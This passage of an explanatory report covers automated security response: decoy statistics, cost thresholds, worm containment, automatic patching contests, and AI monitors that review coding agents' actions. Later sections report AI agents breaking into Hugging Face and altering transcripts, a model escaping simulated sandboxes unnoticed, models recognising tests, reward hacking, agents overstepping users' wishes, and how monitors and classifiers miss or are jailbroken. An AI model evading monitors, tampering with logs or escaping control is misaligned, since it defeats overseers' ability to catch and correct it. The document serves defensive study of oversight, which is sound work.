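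The formula also applies to false positives. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% per action, an honest agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 63% chance of setting off at least one false alarm. A rule that stops an agent at its first alarm would therefore interrupt most long tasks.

The very small escape probabilities depend on independence, which is often a bad assumption. An agent that recognises one decoy may recognise every decoy of the same type. Suppose one attacking agent in five can do this, and the other four have a 1.25% chance of detection per action. The average chance is still 1%, but the results after many actions are very different:

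| Actions taken | Chance of escape if detections are independent | Chance of escape if one agent in five recognises every decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 42.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 20.0% |

The chance of escape in the right-hand column never falls below 20%, however many actions the agents take or however many decoys of the same type the defender adds. A hundred copies of one model wouldn't give the defender a hundred independent chances to detect an escape, since they would probably all recognise the same decoys.

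An agent's ability to recognise decoys can also vary a lot with its instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an attacking agent that identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its instructions included clues, and 19% when they didn't. Tracebit, which sells decoys, warns that AI can sort through large amounts of data to find decoys that don't match their surroundings, and that a successful test three months ago is no longer enough. The company has little reason to exaggerate how easily AI can spot decoys, although it benefits from customers who want frequent updates.

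The defender can reduce the dependence by varying the types of decoy and adding detectors that work in other ways, such as limits on downloads. The attacker's suspicion can also help the defender. In Tracebit's tests, four models succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, but in only two of 40 when a planted report labelled real targets as decoys. According to ITPro, only 10% of organisations say publicly that they use decoys. Others could probably gain by announcing their decoys, as long as they keep the locations secret.

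### Setting the threshold from costs

An automatic response is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than the disruption it can be expected to cause. Let *P* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that the response would prevent and *F* the cost of responding to a false alarm. The company should respond if *P* × *L* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *F*, which means

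*P* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

Suppose that wrongly isolating an account costs £500 in lost work, and isolating it during an attack saves £50,000. Isolating accounts at every alarm then saves money only if more than about 1% of alarms are real. The ordinary detector falls just short, at 0.9%, so using it this way would cost £500,000 a day in lost work and save £450,000. One in 13 of the decoy's alarms is real, so using it would cost £6,000 a year and save £50,000.

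More drastic responses need better evidence, as these invented figures show:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Loss prevented if it is real | Better than doing nothing if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the account down | £5 | £25,000 | 0.02% |
| Isolate the account | £500 | £50,000 | 1% |
| Shut down the whole network | £1 million | £2 million | 33% |

A company whose only automatic response is to shut down the network would have to ignore nearly every alarm. If it can also slow accounts, even the ordinary detector becomes useful, because slowing an account at each alarm would cost about £5,000 a day and save £225,000. A mild response also raises the threshold for a harsher one. Since slowing an account already prevents half the loss, isolating it is better only if the chance of an attack is above about 2%.

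Companies rarely know these costs precisely, and the worst losses are the hardest to estimate. But the formula shows why one threshold won't suit every system. A false stop does much more harm when it blocks access to a hospital's patient records than when it locks a spare laptop, and a missed attack does more harm on a customer database than on the canteen menu.

### Slowing, isolating and stopping

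A graded response can begin with a delay so small that an honest user won't notice it. Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, built a system called pH that works this way. It watches the requests that each program makes to the computer's operating system, such as a request to open a file, and learns which short sequences are normal. It then counts the abnormal requests among the program's last 128. If there are *k* of them, pH delays each new request by

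*c* × 2^*k*

where the computer's owner chooses *c*. If *c* is a hundredth of a second, one abnormal request causes a delay of 0.02 seconds, ten cause a delay of about ten seconds and 20 cause one of nearly three hours. A single false alarm therefore costs almost nothing, while a persistent attack comes to a virtual standstill. If the program behaves normally again, the abnormal requests eventually drop out of the last 128 and the delay disappears.

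The doubling works because, in every intrusion Somayaji and Forrest had studied, the abnormal requests came close together. They tested pH on three attacks that would each have given the intruder full control of the machine. The delays hindered all three, and pH stopped them completely when it also blocked the affected programs from launching others. But pH keeps updating its model of normal behaviour, so it could come to treat an attack as normal.

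A company could slow an AI agent's account after the first weak alarm, isolate it after several, and stop every agent running the same model only if the alarms spread to other accounts. Escalating in stages gives a person or a program time to check the evidence before taking a more drastic step.

Stronger evidence can justify skipping the mild steps. If an account uses a fake password, the company has good reason to isolate it immediately. But since honest agents sometimes use fake credentials too, the isolation should be easy to reverse. Ghifiardi's server cut off only the client that had used the fake key, and only for 15 minutes. A real attacker could return after that, so someone would have to investigate before the block ended or extend it.

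## Automating containment in computer networks

Cutting off one client for 15 minutes is enough only if the attacker has no other way in. An intruder in a company's network often controls several machines and passwords, so a full response takes more steps. Companies have automated some of these steps much more than others.

| Step | What happens | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Something suspicious sets off an alarm, such as a program collecting stored passwords | Software |
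| Confidence test | Someone or something judges whether the evidence justifies acting | Software for the clearest signals, analysts for the rest |
| Isolation | The suspect machine loses its network connections | Software can do it in seconds, but many companies wait for approval |
| Suspension | The account is locked and its open sessions end | As for isolation |
| Replacement of credentials | New passwords and keys replace any that the intruder could have copied | Mostly people |
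| Repair | The intruder's programs are removed and the weakness is fixed | Mostly people |

Hutchins points out that nearly all the security software companies install on their computers can isolate a machine by itself. Isolation should cut the machine off from the internet as well as the company's own network, because an intruder may be sending it orders from outside.

Replacing credentials is harder to automate than isolating a machine or locking an account. Dozens of programs may log in with the same password, and when it changes, each program stops working until it gets the new one. Companies often put this step off to avoid the disruption, Hutchins says, so an intruder they have removed can log straight back in. Hutchins recommends that companies set up their systems beforehand so that they can replace every credential on command.

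The confidence test determines how much of the sequence can run without a person. Elastic, a security software company, recommends alerts based on what a program has done, such as gathering cloud passwords, even for approved AI agents. It treats vaguer signs of an AI intruder, such as repeating a command that has already worked, as background for an analyst and advises against blocking on them alone. That seems right, since legitimate agents also repeat commands.

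AI can also help with the test. Elastic says AI has cut the time its team takes to sort an alert from 30 minutes to under three. But Hutchins thinks defence is harder for AI than attack. An attacker's AI can usually check whether a step has worked, while a defender's has to work out where the intruder is, what it has taken and whether containment succeeded, all without disrupting legitimate work.

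### How quickly defenders have to block a worm

When an attack spreads by itself, as a worm does, defenders can block either the infected machines or the attack's traffic. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) compared the two approaches in simulations. *Address blacklisting* blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, while *content filtering* blocks any message that contains a pattern identifying the worm, regardless of who sent it.

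One study simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine trying ten random addresses a second. A defence succeeded if, in 95% of simulated outbreaks, it kept infections to 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours. Even with every machine on the internet taking part, blacklisting infected machines' addresses had to take effect within 20 minutes, while filtering out the worm's traffic could take up to two hours. These limits included the time needed to detect an infection, warn everyone and turn on the block.

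The 20-minute limit follows from how long an infected machine takes to find a victim. There are 2^32 possible addresses, so the average time is

2^32 / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,193 seconds

or just under 20 minutes. If defenders blacklist each infected machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. If they take longer, the worm keeps ahead of them, because they have to detect every infected machine separately. A filter needs only one detection to stop all the copies, so it can arrive later and still work.

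These deadlines are probably too strict for Code Red, since the simulated worm would double about every 14 minutes and the real one took about 37. The deadlines are much shorter for faster worms. When each infected machine tried 100 addresses a second, keeping infections to 10% required blacklisting within three minutes or filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 addresses a second, even filtering had to start within two minutes. Slammer spread almost as fast as that simulated worm, because it tried enough addresses to make up for having fewer vulnerable machines to infect.

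Fast reactions could not make up for gaps in coverage. With filters at the edge of three quarters of customer networks and a two-hour reaction time, the Code Red-like worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 largest internet providers, which also carry other networks' traffic, kept that share below 5%.

Against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, however, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18%, no matter how quickly they reacted. Their filters covered 98.9% of the paths between vulnerable machines, but the worm could still spread through the other 1.1%. Infections would double about every two hours on those paths alone, or about 11 times a day, compared with about every minute and a half without filters. A company has the same problem if its security software can't isolate some of its machines, such as old servers.

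### Alerts that carry their own proof

A filter that has to start within two minutes leaves people no time to check the alarm, and a false alarm could block honest traffic everywhere. Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2005), in *Vigilante*, proposed alerts that any computer could check for itself. Their system works as follows:

1. Some computers run closely monitored copies of common programs as decoys.
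2. When incoming messages take control of a decoy program, the computer records them and builds an alert.
3. It sends the alert to other computers.
4. Each recipient replays the messages against its own copy of the program, inside a sealed-off virtual machine. If the attack takes control there too, the recipient knows that its program is vulnerable.
5. The recipient then analyses how the attack worked and creates a filter to block it.

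Recipients don't have to trust the sender, because a forged alert fails the replay. The check produces no false positives, and the filters blocked no harmless traffic in the experiments. All the steps were fast on an ordinary computer of the time:

| Worm | Creating the alert | Checking it | Creating the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 0.018 seconds | 0.010 seconds | 0.024 seconds |
| Blaster | 0.206 seconds | 0.018 seconds | 0.273 seconds |
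| Code Red | 2.667 seconds | 0.075 seconds | 3.402 seconds |

In a simulated network of 500,000 computers, an alert took about 2.5 seconds to reach almost all the vulnerable ones. Costa and colleagues found that if one susceptible computer in 1,000 was a detector, fewer than 5% of the others became infected. This held even for the Slammer worm, and even when infected machines flooded the network with fake alerts. Some infections were unavoidable because a worm would reach about 1,000 susceptible computers on average before it hit a detector.

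The system could still miss attacks. Some depend on the exact timing of events inside a program and might not work when replayed. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password may not exploit any software flaw. In that case there is nothing to replay, and the company must again judge how likely the alarm is to be real.

### Traffic floods are an easy case

Automatic defences already work at machine speed against traffic floods, in which attackers send a website or network more data than it can handle. In May 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for websites, automatically blocked a flood that peaked at 7.3 terabits a second, a record at the time. The flood delivered 37.4 terabytes in 45 seconds, too little time for most people to read an alert and respond. Cloudflare's software samples the traffic, looks for features that the flood's messages share and creates a rule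 to drop whatever matches. The rule expires after the flood stops.

Attackers can't hide a flood of that size, so it is easy to detect. Mistakes also do little harm and are easy to reverse. If the filter drops an honest visitor's message, the visitor's computer will usually send it again, and the page loads slightly late. The filter stops the traffic before it reaches the victim, so there is no intruder to remove afterwards. Someone using a stolen password is much harder to detect, and isolating the wrong server can do far more harm than delaying a web page. Success against floods is therefore weak evidence of how well automation would handle an intrusion.

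### The accidental end of WannaCry

WannaCry, the ransomware worm of May 2017, was stopped by luck. Hutchins, who described the day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned. He registered the address about seven hours after the outbreak began. Researchers often do this to count infected machines as they connect. But WannaCry was programmed to quit before encrypting any files if the address answered, so registering it also shut the worm down.

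The worm encrypted a couple of hundred thousand computers, according to Hutchins, but reached between 3 million and 16 million, and copies of it are still spreading. Machines that could not connect to the address had no protection, and criminals tried to knock the address offline by flooding it with traffic. A version of the worm without the check would have kept encrypting files. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, so most victims could have avoided the attack by installing it, without relying on luck.

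### The cost of automatic patching

Blocking an attack leaves the flaw it exploits in place, and repair can be slow. Moore and colleagues report that most of the machines vulnerable to Code Red went unrepaired until 16 days into the epidemic, and that thousands still had the flaw after six weeks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has run two contests to see whether machines could repair flaws faster.

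In the Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven systems attacked and defended copies of the same programs without human help. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* records 96 rounds in just over nine hours, or about one every six minutes. For each program in each round, a system's score was

availability × security × evaluation × 100

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch broke the program or made it use too many resources. The security score ranged from 1 to 2, depending on how well the program withstood rivals' attacks. The evaluation score, also from 1 to 2, was higher for successful attacks on rivals.

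In *The Only Winning Move*, fuzyll (2016) used the official data to calculate that a system that did nothing would have scored about 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042, even though it was inactive for roughly the last 30 rounds because data was reaching it too slowly.

Doing nothing scored well because successful attacks were rare. The totals imply that there were 1,422 chances to attack a program in a given round, and that a system succeeded against at least one rival in only 259 (18%) of them. The rest of the time, a patch could only lose points. An unpatched program earned 200 points if nobody attacked it successfully and 100 if its defences failed completely. A fully secure patched program earned 200 points multiplied by its availability. A patch that reduced availability by 10% was therefore worth using only if the chance of a successful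 attack was above 20%.

The estimate may overstate how well the idle system would have done, as fuzyll acknowledges, because some attacks that failed against patched rivals might have worked on it. But the real systems also lost points by patching. Slides from ISSISP, a security summer school, in 2017 compare the points each system gained on programs that rivals had attacked successfully with the points it lost on the others. Mechaphish gained 13,162 points and lost 25,308, and five of the seven systems lost more than they gained. Mayhem ranked sixth for security but first for availability.

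*The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) explains how Mayhem, a system built by Brumley's company, decided whether to patch a program. Mayhem tested several versions of each patch to see whether they broke functions or slowed the program. If a patch added more than 5% overhead, keeping the flawed version could be better. Another system, Rubeus, started well but fell to fourth because its patching slowed the software it was protecting, according to TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap*.

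*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) suggests that automatic patching may have harmed availability too much to be practical, but warns that a single score can reward bad security. In the contest, a successful attack removed at most half the points for one program in one round. A real company could lose its whole customer database, so it should accept a larger slowdown to prevent an attack.

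Mayhem then competed against human teams under rules that directly penalised patching. A newly patched program automatically failed its availability checks for one round (LegitBS, 2016). Mayhem finished last of the 15 teams, though it was ahead of some of them on two of the three days.

### AI systems that find and fix flaws

DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, used language models and real open-source software. Organisers planted 63 flaws for the August 2025 final. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54, patched 43, and submitted patches in an average of 45 minutes. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

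DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts more than repairs as tasks, including proving that a flaw existed, assessing a bug report and linking related findings. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that they patched. One team working alone might spend less per patch, since the seven duplicated much of each other's work.

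The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts 25, of which the teams patched 12. Just after the final, DARPA had counted 18 found and 11 patched.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether patches that passed every automatic test were correct. They ran two AI patching tools on the planted flaws and had experts review the patches that passed. Of these, 20 of the 53 from Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, were wrong, as were 26 of the 57 from a simpler tool. Some stopped a program from crashing without fixing the cause, and others introduced new bugs. One patch made an image program show the wrong colours along edges.

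The better contest systems had lower error rates, with 16 to 21% of their patches wrong. One finalist, Shellphish, had no incorrect patches, possibly because it tested each one with random inputs for five minutes, but it earned less than a third of the winner's points for patching. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but they still need better tests, because a test can't catch a change in behaviour that it doesn't cover.

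Reliability mattered even more to the scores. The systems had to run unattended for about 143 hours, and the second- and third-placed ones largely stopped scoring partway through, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. The winner, Team Atlanta, kept working throughout and scored almost 80% more than the runner-up. A company that relies on an automatic defence also needs an alarm that goes off when the defence stops working.

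By March 2026 the finalists had used their tools to find 83 flaws in more than 30 real software projects, including Linux and Android, Cybersecurity Dive reports. But Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure operators. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their systems, and others couldn't get permission to use them.

Writing a patch in 45 minutes is fast, given that most of the attacks CrowdStrike saw on newly demonstrated flaws took place within 48 hours. But the patch protects nobody until an operator installs it, which can take weeks. Installing every patch immediately would also be risky, because a bad update can take down computers around the world, as one from CrowdStrike did in 2024.

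### Hardening the network first

Hutchins recommends that companies make their networks harder to move through before they pay for faster responses. Windows can store passwords in an isolated part of a computer, where an intruder who controls the rest of it can't copy them. It can also give each computer a different administrator password, so that a password stolen from one doesn't work on the others. Firewalls can stop employees' computers from connecting to each other, which they rarely need to do.

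To test these measures, a company can give professional attackers an ordinary workstation and login and ask them to reach its most valuable data. Hutchins wants the network's design or an automatic rule to stop the attackers, so that the company doesn't depend on analysts noticing them in time.

A company can't patch a flaw that nobody has found yet. Moore and colleagues expected serious flaws to remain common, so they thought prevention alone would not stop worms. The 83 flaws that AI found by March 2026, some of them in widely used and closely studied software, suggest they were right. Hutchins argues that an intruder who exploits an unknown flaw still has to cross a network that the defender controls, where other defences can catch the intruder. This is convincing if the flaw is on an employee's laptop, but less so if the flawed machine holds the valuable data, as a file server open to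 the internet might, because the intruder may not need to go any further.

Hardening also gives defenders more time to respond. In the worm model, halving the number of vulnerable machines doubles the time an infected machine takes to find a victim. If owners had patched 90% of the vulnerable machines before the simulated Code Red outbreak, the deadline for blacklisting would have gone from about 20 minutes to more than three hours, a deadline people might be able to meet. For Slammer, it would have gone from about 14 seconds to less than two and a half minutes, so even a well-patched internet would have needed an automatic response.

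## Using AI models to watch AI agents

A network filter can stop a worm because every copy sends much the same message. But an AI agent's most harmful action may be an ordinary command, such as deleting a folder, that is right for one task and disastrous for another. Someone therefore has to work out what the command would do and whether the user wanted it. At first, users did this themselves by approving each risky command. Yet users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many probably click without reading, so AI companies have started using other AI models to check commands.

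### Three places for a monitor

An inline monitor can do the approving in the user's place. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where it can read files, edit some of them and run programs but can't use the internet. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains what happens when the agent wants to go further:

1. The agent asks for permission, for example to contact a website.
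2. A second AI agent receives the request, along with a shortened record of the conversation and of earlier actions.
3. The reviewer approves or refuses the request and gives a reason.
4. After a refusal, the first agent has to find a safer way or ask the user.
5. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, the software interrupts the agent.

The last step is a circuit breaker that stops an agent if it keeps trying to do something it isn't allowed to do. Actions inside the sandbox are not reviewed.

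An asynchronous monitor reads the record of what an agent did, the reasoning it wrote down, or both. OpenAI expanded this kind of monitoring after the July 2026 intrusion, and says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitor needs an accurate record. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the July agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI says none of the tampering it saw affected the logs that its monitors read. Designers can prevent such tampering by keeping the logs where the agent can't write to them.

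A probe reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Engineers find the weights *w* and the constant *b* by training the probe on examples of harmful and harmless conversations. The model already computes its activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model as a monitor would take about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

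Probes can also watch for bad behaviour by agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is cheating to score well on a task. However, a company that uses someone else's model over the internet usually can't see its activations, so it has to rely on the provider to run the probe. A probe may also miss kinds of harm that weren't in its training examples.

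### Passing suspicious cases to a more careful check

Careful review takes time and computing power, and most actions are harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage review system. The agent can read files, and edit those within the project, without review. For most other actions, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, the same model rereads the material and reasons in writing before making the final decision.

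| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases of overstepping missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then careful check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful check eliminates about 95% of the mistaken blocks but more than doubles the misses. It can overturn a block but isn't run on actions that the quick check allowed, so it can't reduce misses. The 17% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

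The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might win approval for a bad action. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. Anthropic found that including this material made the reviewer worse at catching overstepping.

### The cost of reviewing 1,000 actions an hour

An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour takes one every 3.6 seconds. Suppose a careful review takes three seconds and costs two cents, while a quick check takes half a second and costs a fifth of a cent. Suppose the quick check also flags 8.5% of actions, the same rate as for harmless actions in Anthropic's test.

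One source for the share of actions that need high privileges is *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). In its illustration of how OpenAI's staff use Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions, or 72 in every 1,000, had to leave the sandbox.

| What the company reviews | Delay per 1,000 actions | Time to finish them | Cost | What remains exposed |
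|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, carefully, before it happens | 50 minutes | 1 hour 50 minutes | $20 | Harm that the reviewer doesn't recognise |
| Every action quickly, then 85 carefully | 13 minutes | 1 hour 13 minutes | $3.70 | The same, plus harm that the quick check lets through |
| Only the 72 high-privilege actions, carefully | 4 minutes | 1 hour 4 minutes | $1.44 | Unrecognised harm, plus everything the agent does inside the sandbox |
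| Every action, carefully, but afterwards | None | 1 hour | $20 | Unrecognised harm, plus everything the agent does before someone stops it |

Reviewing every action carefully would almost halve the agent's speed, while reviewing only the high-privilege ones would barely slow it. But the faster option is safe only if the sandbox contains nothing valuable. If the customer database is in the sandbox, the agent can delete it without review.

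Users can also weaken the boundary. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, and a Python program can do almost anything. Claude Code ignores such broad permissions while its automatic reviewer is on.

Reviewing actions afterwards can leave a long gap before anyone intervenes. OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. Once paged about a severe case, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. If both steps took the full time, the agent could take another 1,000 actions. Companies can combine later review with classifiers that block actions, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists both among the company's internal safeguards.

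At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, reviewing all 1,000 actions would also block about four harmless ones an hour. The agent usually only has to try again, but Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after 20 blocks in a session. False alarms alone would reach that limit in about five hours, or in almost three days if the company reviewed only 72 actions an hour and the rate stayed the same.

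### How many harmful actions reviewers catch

OpenAI's reviewer checked 720 actions and refused only seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Trębacz and colleagues measured the reviewer's reliability mainly on invented cases. It caught 90.3% of actions that overstepped the user's wishes and 99.3% of those caused by instructions an outsider had planted. In a harder test, it refused at least one action in 96.1% of the harmful runs.

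Anthropic published newer results for Claude Code in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of them. The testers also got worse over time, blocking only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

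Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, then attacked the reviewer with invented cases. The reviewer missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Anthropic hadn't seen some of the cases, so the reviewer didn't improve only by learning the answers. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would normally do, so the 7% doesn't predict how often the reviewer misses harm in everyday use.

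Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, another testing company, to try 720 attacks that used planted instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on. Only 0.09% succeeded without it, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so the test shows little about how much the reviewer helps. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with the agent unrestricted and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer on, which means the reviewer stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version, so its result may be out of date.

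### Monitors for conversations

The Constitutional Classifiers, which guard Anthropic's models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, have faced much longer attacks. Anthropic writes rules about what the model may discuss and uses them to generate training examples for the classifiers. The first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. But it needed 23.7% more computing power and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

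In the newer version, a probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines their scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing cost at about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
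|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate checks on questions and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest design's saving in computing power is large and convincing, but its improvement in security is less certain. If it were no more secure than the earlier design, testers would still have found only about four serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. A serious weakness was an attack that got detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

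The fall in refusals is also smaller than Anthropic's comparison of 0.05% with 2025's 0.38% suggests. A later build of the 2025 approach, shown in the table as the earlier design, refused only 0.073%. The two designs between that build and the newest one refused less than 0.05%.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest design without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on all eight questions. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an automated system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty hunters together, so hours of human testing are no longer the hardest test available. Guarding an agent also differs from guarding a conversation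 about weapons, because whether an agent's command is harmful can depend on where the agent runs it.

### Why agents are getting harder to monitor

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

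The less a model needs to write down its reasoning, the less a monitor has to read. Without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier models. These figures come from a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

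Monitors that see only an agent's actions can also fail. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Those attempts exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It still considers monitoring useful.

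AISI also found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. This makes the test results harder to trust, because a model might behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. If it does, a monitor's success rate in tests may not hold in ordinary use.

Reading a model's internal activations can reveal suspicions that it doesn't write down. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative ones. In some cases, the descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't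 say so. However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true.

Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in monitors for its working systems. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the tools are becoming more urgent as models do more reasoning without writing it down. But on 3 December Lindsey's team said they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

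### Monitors with the same blind spots

An AI monitor can be as fast as the agent it watches, because both run on similar hardware. A company that runs ten times as many agents can also run ten times as many monitors. But a monitor must also recognise harm, and it may be less capable than the agent because companies want reviews to be quick and cheap. OpenAI's reviewer was GPT-5.4 with little time to reason, although Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models spotted risks better. They also found that people could sometimes mislead the reviewer, and they warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims.

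A monitor can sometimes catch an agent that is more capable than it is. In AISI's sandbox test, the monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, perhaps because those escapes left more evidence.

A stronger monitor may still make the same mistakes as the agent. Anthropic found that in most of its reviewer's misses, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An overeager agent makes much the same mistake. If the company uses the same model for both jobs, or trains two models on similar data, the reviewer may be least reliable in exactly the cases where the agent goes wrong.

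Adding a person doesn't necessarily help much. In Anthropic's study, the AI reviewer blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and human testers blocked only six of the 116 it missed. The testers would have blocked about 16 of those if their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's.

A better remedy is to combine monitors that use different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, although all of them learned from similar examples. The probe and classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers did, and used less computing power. But a probe that looks for signs of wrongdoing may find none when an agent mistakes a live database for a test copy.

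Checking an agent's actions and reading its reasoning can complement each other. A reviewer that ignores the reasoning can still block a harmful command when the agent conceals its aims, and a monitor that reads the reasoning might detect a harmful plan while each action still looks harmless.

Ordinary access controls cover part of the remaining gap because they don't depend on recognising harm. OpenAI lets its own Codex agents contact expected websites, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents had acted against real people. It resumed most of its testing only after tightening controls on internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

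Access controls can have flaws too, and the July agents found some in OpenAI's. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that nobody can contain what they can't see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with AI. This is a good reason to monitor agents even inside a sandbox, since an escape might otherwise go unnoticed.

Tight access controls also leave a reviewer with fewer decisions to make. At two cents each, reviewing an agent's 1,000 actions would cost $20. If only 72 of those actions could do serious harm, the company could spend the same $20 on those alone, or about 28 cents each. The extra money per action could pay for a stronger model, or for several monitors that look at different evidence.

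## Connecting the alarm to the stop: Knight Capital and the Hugging Face intrusion

A monitor that reviews an agent's actions afterwards can only raise an alarm. The harm continues until an automatic rule or a person with the authority to do so stops the agent. In 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading, although its computers had been sending staff error messages since before the market opened. Two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's staff had investigated an alert about the same kind of test and let the run continue.

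### Knight Capital's faulty router

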